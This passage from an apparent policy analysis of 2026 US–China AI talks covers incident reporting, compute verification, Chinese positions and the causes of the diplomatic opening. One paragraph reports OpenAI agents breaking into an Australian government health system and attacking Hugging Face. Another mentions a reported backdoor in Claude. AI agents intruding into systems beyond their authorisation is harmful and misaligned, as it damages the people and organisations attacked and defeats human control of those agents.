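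| Incident notification | Accidents it decides to report | It might find evidence if the accident reached American computers | Agreed in principle, with no published definition of an incident |
| Exchange of testing practice | How it evaluates models | It could repeat some tests on models China has released | Expected by Bessent |
| Human control of military AI | Nothing beyond the promise | No method announced | Described by Bessent after Shenzhen |
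| Compute verification | The number, location or use of its chips | Inspectors, records or devices | Not agreed |

Incident notification could still help verification later. It would require officials who know whom to call, and it would show whether each government reports accidents that embarrass its own companies. But a government can report an accident without revealing how many chips it has. China would also choose what to report, while verification requires inspectors who can find what China would prefer to leave out.

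Exchanging testing methods is also of limited use for verification. American laboratories can already download and test Chinese models whose weights are public, without Beijing's consent, but they can't use such tests to find an unreleased model or count the chips used to train it.

Neither government's announcements mention a request for compute verification, so the record does not show that China refused it. The United States might reject a reciprocal arrangement before China had to decide. Trump told the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation", according to VOA. Admitting Chinese inspectors to American data centres would go much further than the minimal limits he described to NBC.

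### Chinese views of cooperation

Chinese officials regularly support AI safety while opposing American technology restrictions. Xi used part of his speech at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai in July 2026 to call for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response, and urged countries to "ensure that AI is always under human control" (Xiao, 2026, *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*).

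Xi's call for monitoring could mean that each government should watch its own companies. It does not commit China to letting foreigners do so.

The foreign ministry has used similar language about cooperation but prefers institutions that Washington does not control. On 28 September, its spokesman Guo Jiakun said China was ready to continue the dialogue with the United States but wanted the United Nations to have the central role in AI governance, according to Xinhua's *米国とＡＩ政府間対話などで意思疎通維持へ 中国外交部* (2026).

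Asked on 16 November about an AI supply-chain agreement between the United States and nine other countries, spokeswoman Mao Ning objected to ideological divisions and "closed, exclusive" circles, according to China News Service's *外交部：关于中美元首会晤双方保持着沟通* (2026). Beijing would probably object to an inspection body made up of American allies on the same grounds. It might find a UN body easier to accept, though its general support for the UN does not mean it would open a chip factory to UN inspectors.

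Xiao Qian, deputy director of the Tsinghua centre where Dong works, blames both governments for poor preparation. Washington talks about shared risks while expanding sanctions and export controls, and Beijing had not publicly set out what it wanted from the renewed dialogue. Xiao advises both sides to avoid new restrictions just before talks and to start by designating emergency contacts. This position is more moderate than insisting that Washington lift its controls first, because it allows for cooperation while some remain.

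Xiao also gives examples of distrust spreading to the security tools that verification would need. A Chinese vulnerability database reported what it called a backdoor in Anthropic's Claude, and Alibaba then banned its staff from using the model internally. The United States restricted imports of some Chinese robots and power equipment on cybersecurity grounds. Governments that suspect each other's ordinary products will probably demand a lot of evidence before they allow monitoring devices into their data centres.

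Dong makes the strongest Chinese argument for cooperating despite distrust. Dong thinks cooperation should come before trust, although governments often say they must rebuild trust first. During the Cold War, the superpowers used satellites, seismic monitors and inspections because they did not trust each other.

Dong proposes outside tests of a model's dangerous abilities before release, followed by records of which model ran, which tools it used and what it did. Operators could not alter these records without leaving evidence. Cryptography could prove some facts to an outsider without exposing the model or its data. Dong wants this verification to be "continuous, independent and jointly designed", and does not require the United States to remove its export controls before work on it starts.

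Distrust makes verification more useful, but it also makes governments more afraid to let a verifier in. Dong proposes reducing that fear through joint design and limited disclosure. But the proposal mainly covers testing models and recording their behaviour, and would not require China to declare all its chips or admit inspectors to its factories. Because Dong is a scholar, the article is better evidence that an influential university tolerates the argument than that the government accepts it.

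### What caused the opening in 2026

Washington partly eased the controls in January by allowing H200 sales to China, and Trump and Xi agreed to talk in May. If the easing led to the agreement, Beijing should have become less cooperative when Washington tightened the controls again.

Washington unintentionally tested this when it restricted Chinese access to overseas data centres on 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting. Beijing threatened countermeasures, but Trump and Xi still met, and NDTV reports that the Chinese account of the meeting included a promise of more cooperation on AI. That does not rule out easing as a cause, because cancelling a summit at the last minute would have hurt Beijing much more than declining an ordinary meeting.

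Trump had also put off tougher chip limits, according to American media reports cited in Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* (2026), which quotes him saying he did not want to insult China just before arriving. He suggested that the United States could sell China Blackwell chips in two or three years, once they were no longer the most advanced. Beijing could therefore still hope for some easing of the restrictions.

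Continued pressure could explain the same events. China was still short of computing power in 2026, and Remler told the Los Angeles Times that leaders of its top AI laboratories had openly complained about this. He said many Chinese technologists were impressed by Mythos "to the point of despair", and some said they might never catch their American competitors. Their reaction fits McGuire's view that fear of a widening gap will make China negotiate.

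But China was also under chip controls in 2024, when its delegation in Geneva showed little interest in American safety concerns, so the controls alone can't explain why the 2026 talks went better. They may have contributed if the lack of chips became more frightening as models improved. In that case, Washington could not assume that tighter controls would have the same effect without another model as alarming as Mythos.

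Alarm about AI would help explain the subject of the agreements, since a channel for reporting AI incidents is a natural response to a model that can break into computer systems. An OpenAI agent entered an Australian government health system in June, and other OpenAI agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July. These incidents may have made the September agreement more urgent, but they happened too late to explain why the leaders agreed to a dialogue in May.

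Alarm may also have changed the US government's attitude more than China's. The Trump administration had earlier shown little interest in continuing the talks, whereas Xi had supported an emergency channel in 2023. If China was already willing to talk and the United States became willing in 2026, the opening is not evidence that China's attitude changed much.

Trade diplomacy explains the form of the dialogue better than the other theories. Trade officials led the September session, and the leaders were also negotiating tariffs, farm purchases and an extension of their trade truce to 10 January 2027. In The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, George Chen of the consultancy The Asia Group says governments may choose easier subjects first to show results and build trust. He was talking about agriculture, but a general dialogue on AI also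 let both leaders announce progress without settling their dispute over chips.

Beijing also had reason to protect its relationship with Trump. Alicia Garcia Herrero told NDTV that Chinese officials attributed the latest curbs to divisions within his administration and needed him to prevent more. If she is right, China may agree to AI talks partly to avoid further chip restrictions. Washington would then have some leverage to bring China to talks, but this would not give it access to Chinese data centres.

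The order of events can't show which of these explanations is right. Between January and May, Washington eased one control and kept most of the others, Anthropic announced Mythos, and the leaders prepared a summit during a trade truce. Under any of the four explanations, we would expect talks to begin at about that time. The talks also involve only one pair of governments, and there is no comparable case in which China faced Mythos without the chip controls.

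Future events could make it somewhat easier to tell these explanations apart. If the trade truce collapsed but the incident channel kept working, alarm would become a more convincing explanation than trade diplomacy. If Congress passed a permanent chip ban while the truce held and Beijing then withdrew from the AI dialogue, that would support the distrust explanation. China could also stay in the dialogue after such a ban and still refuse to let inspectors see its chips, because attending talks is a much smaller concession.
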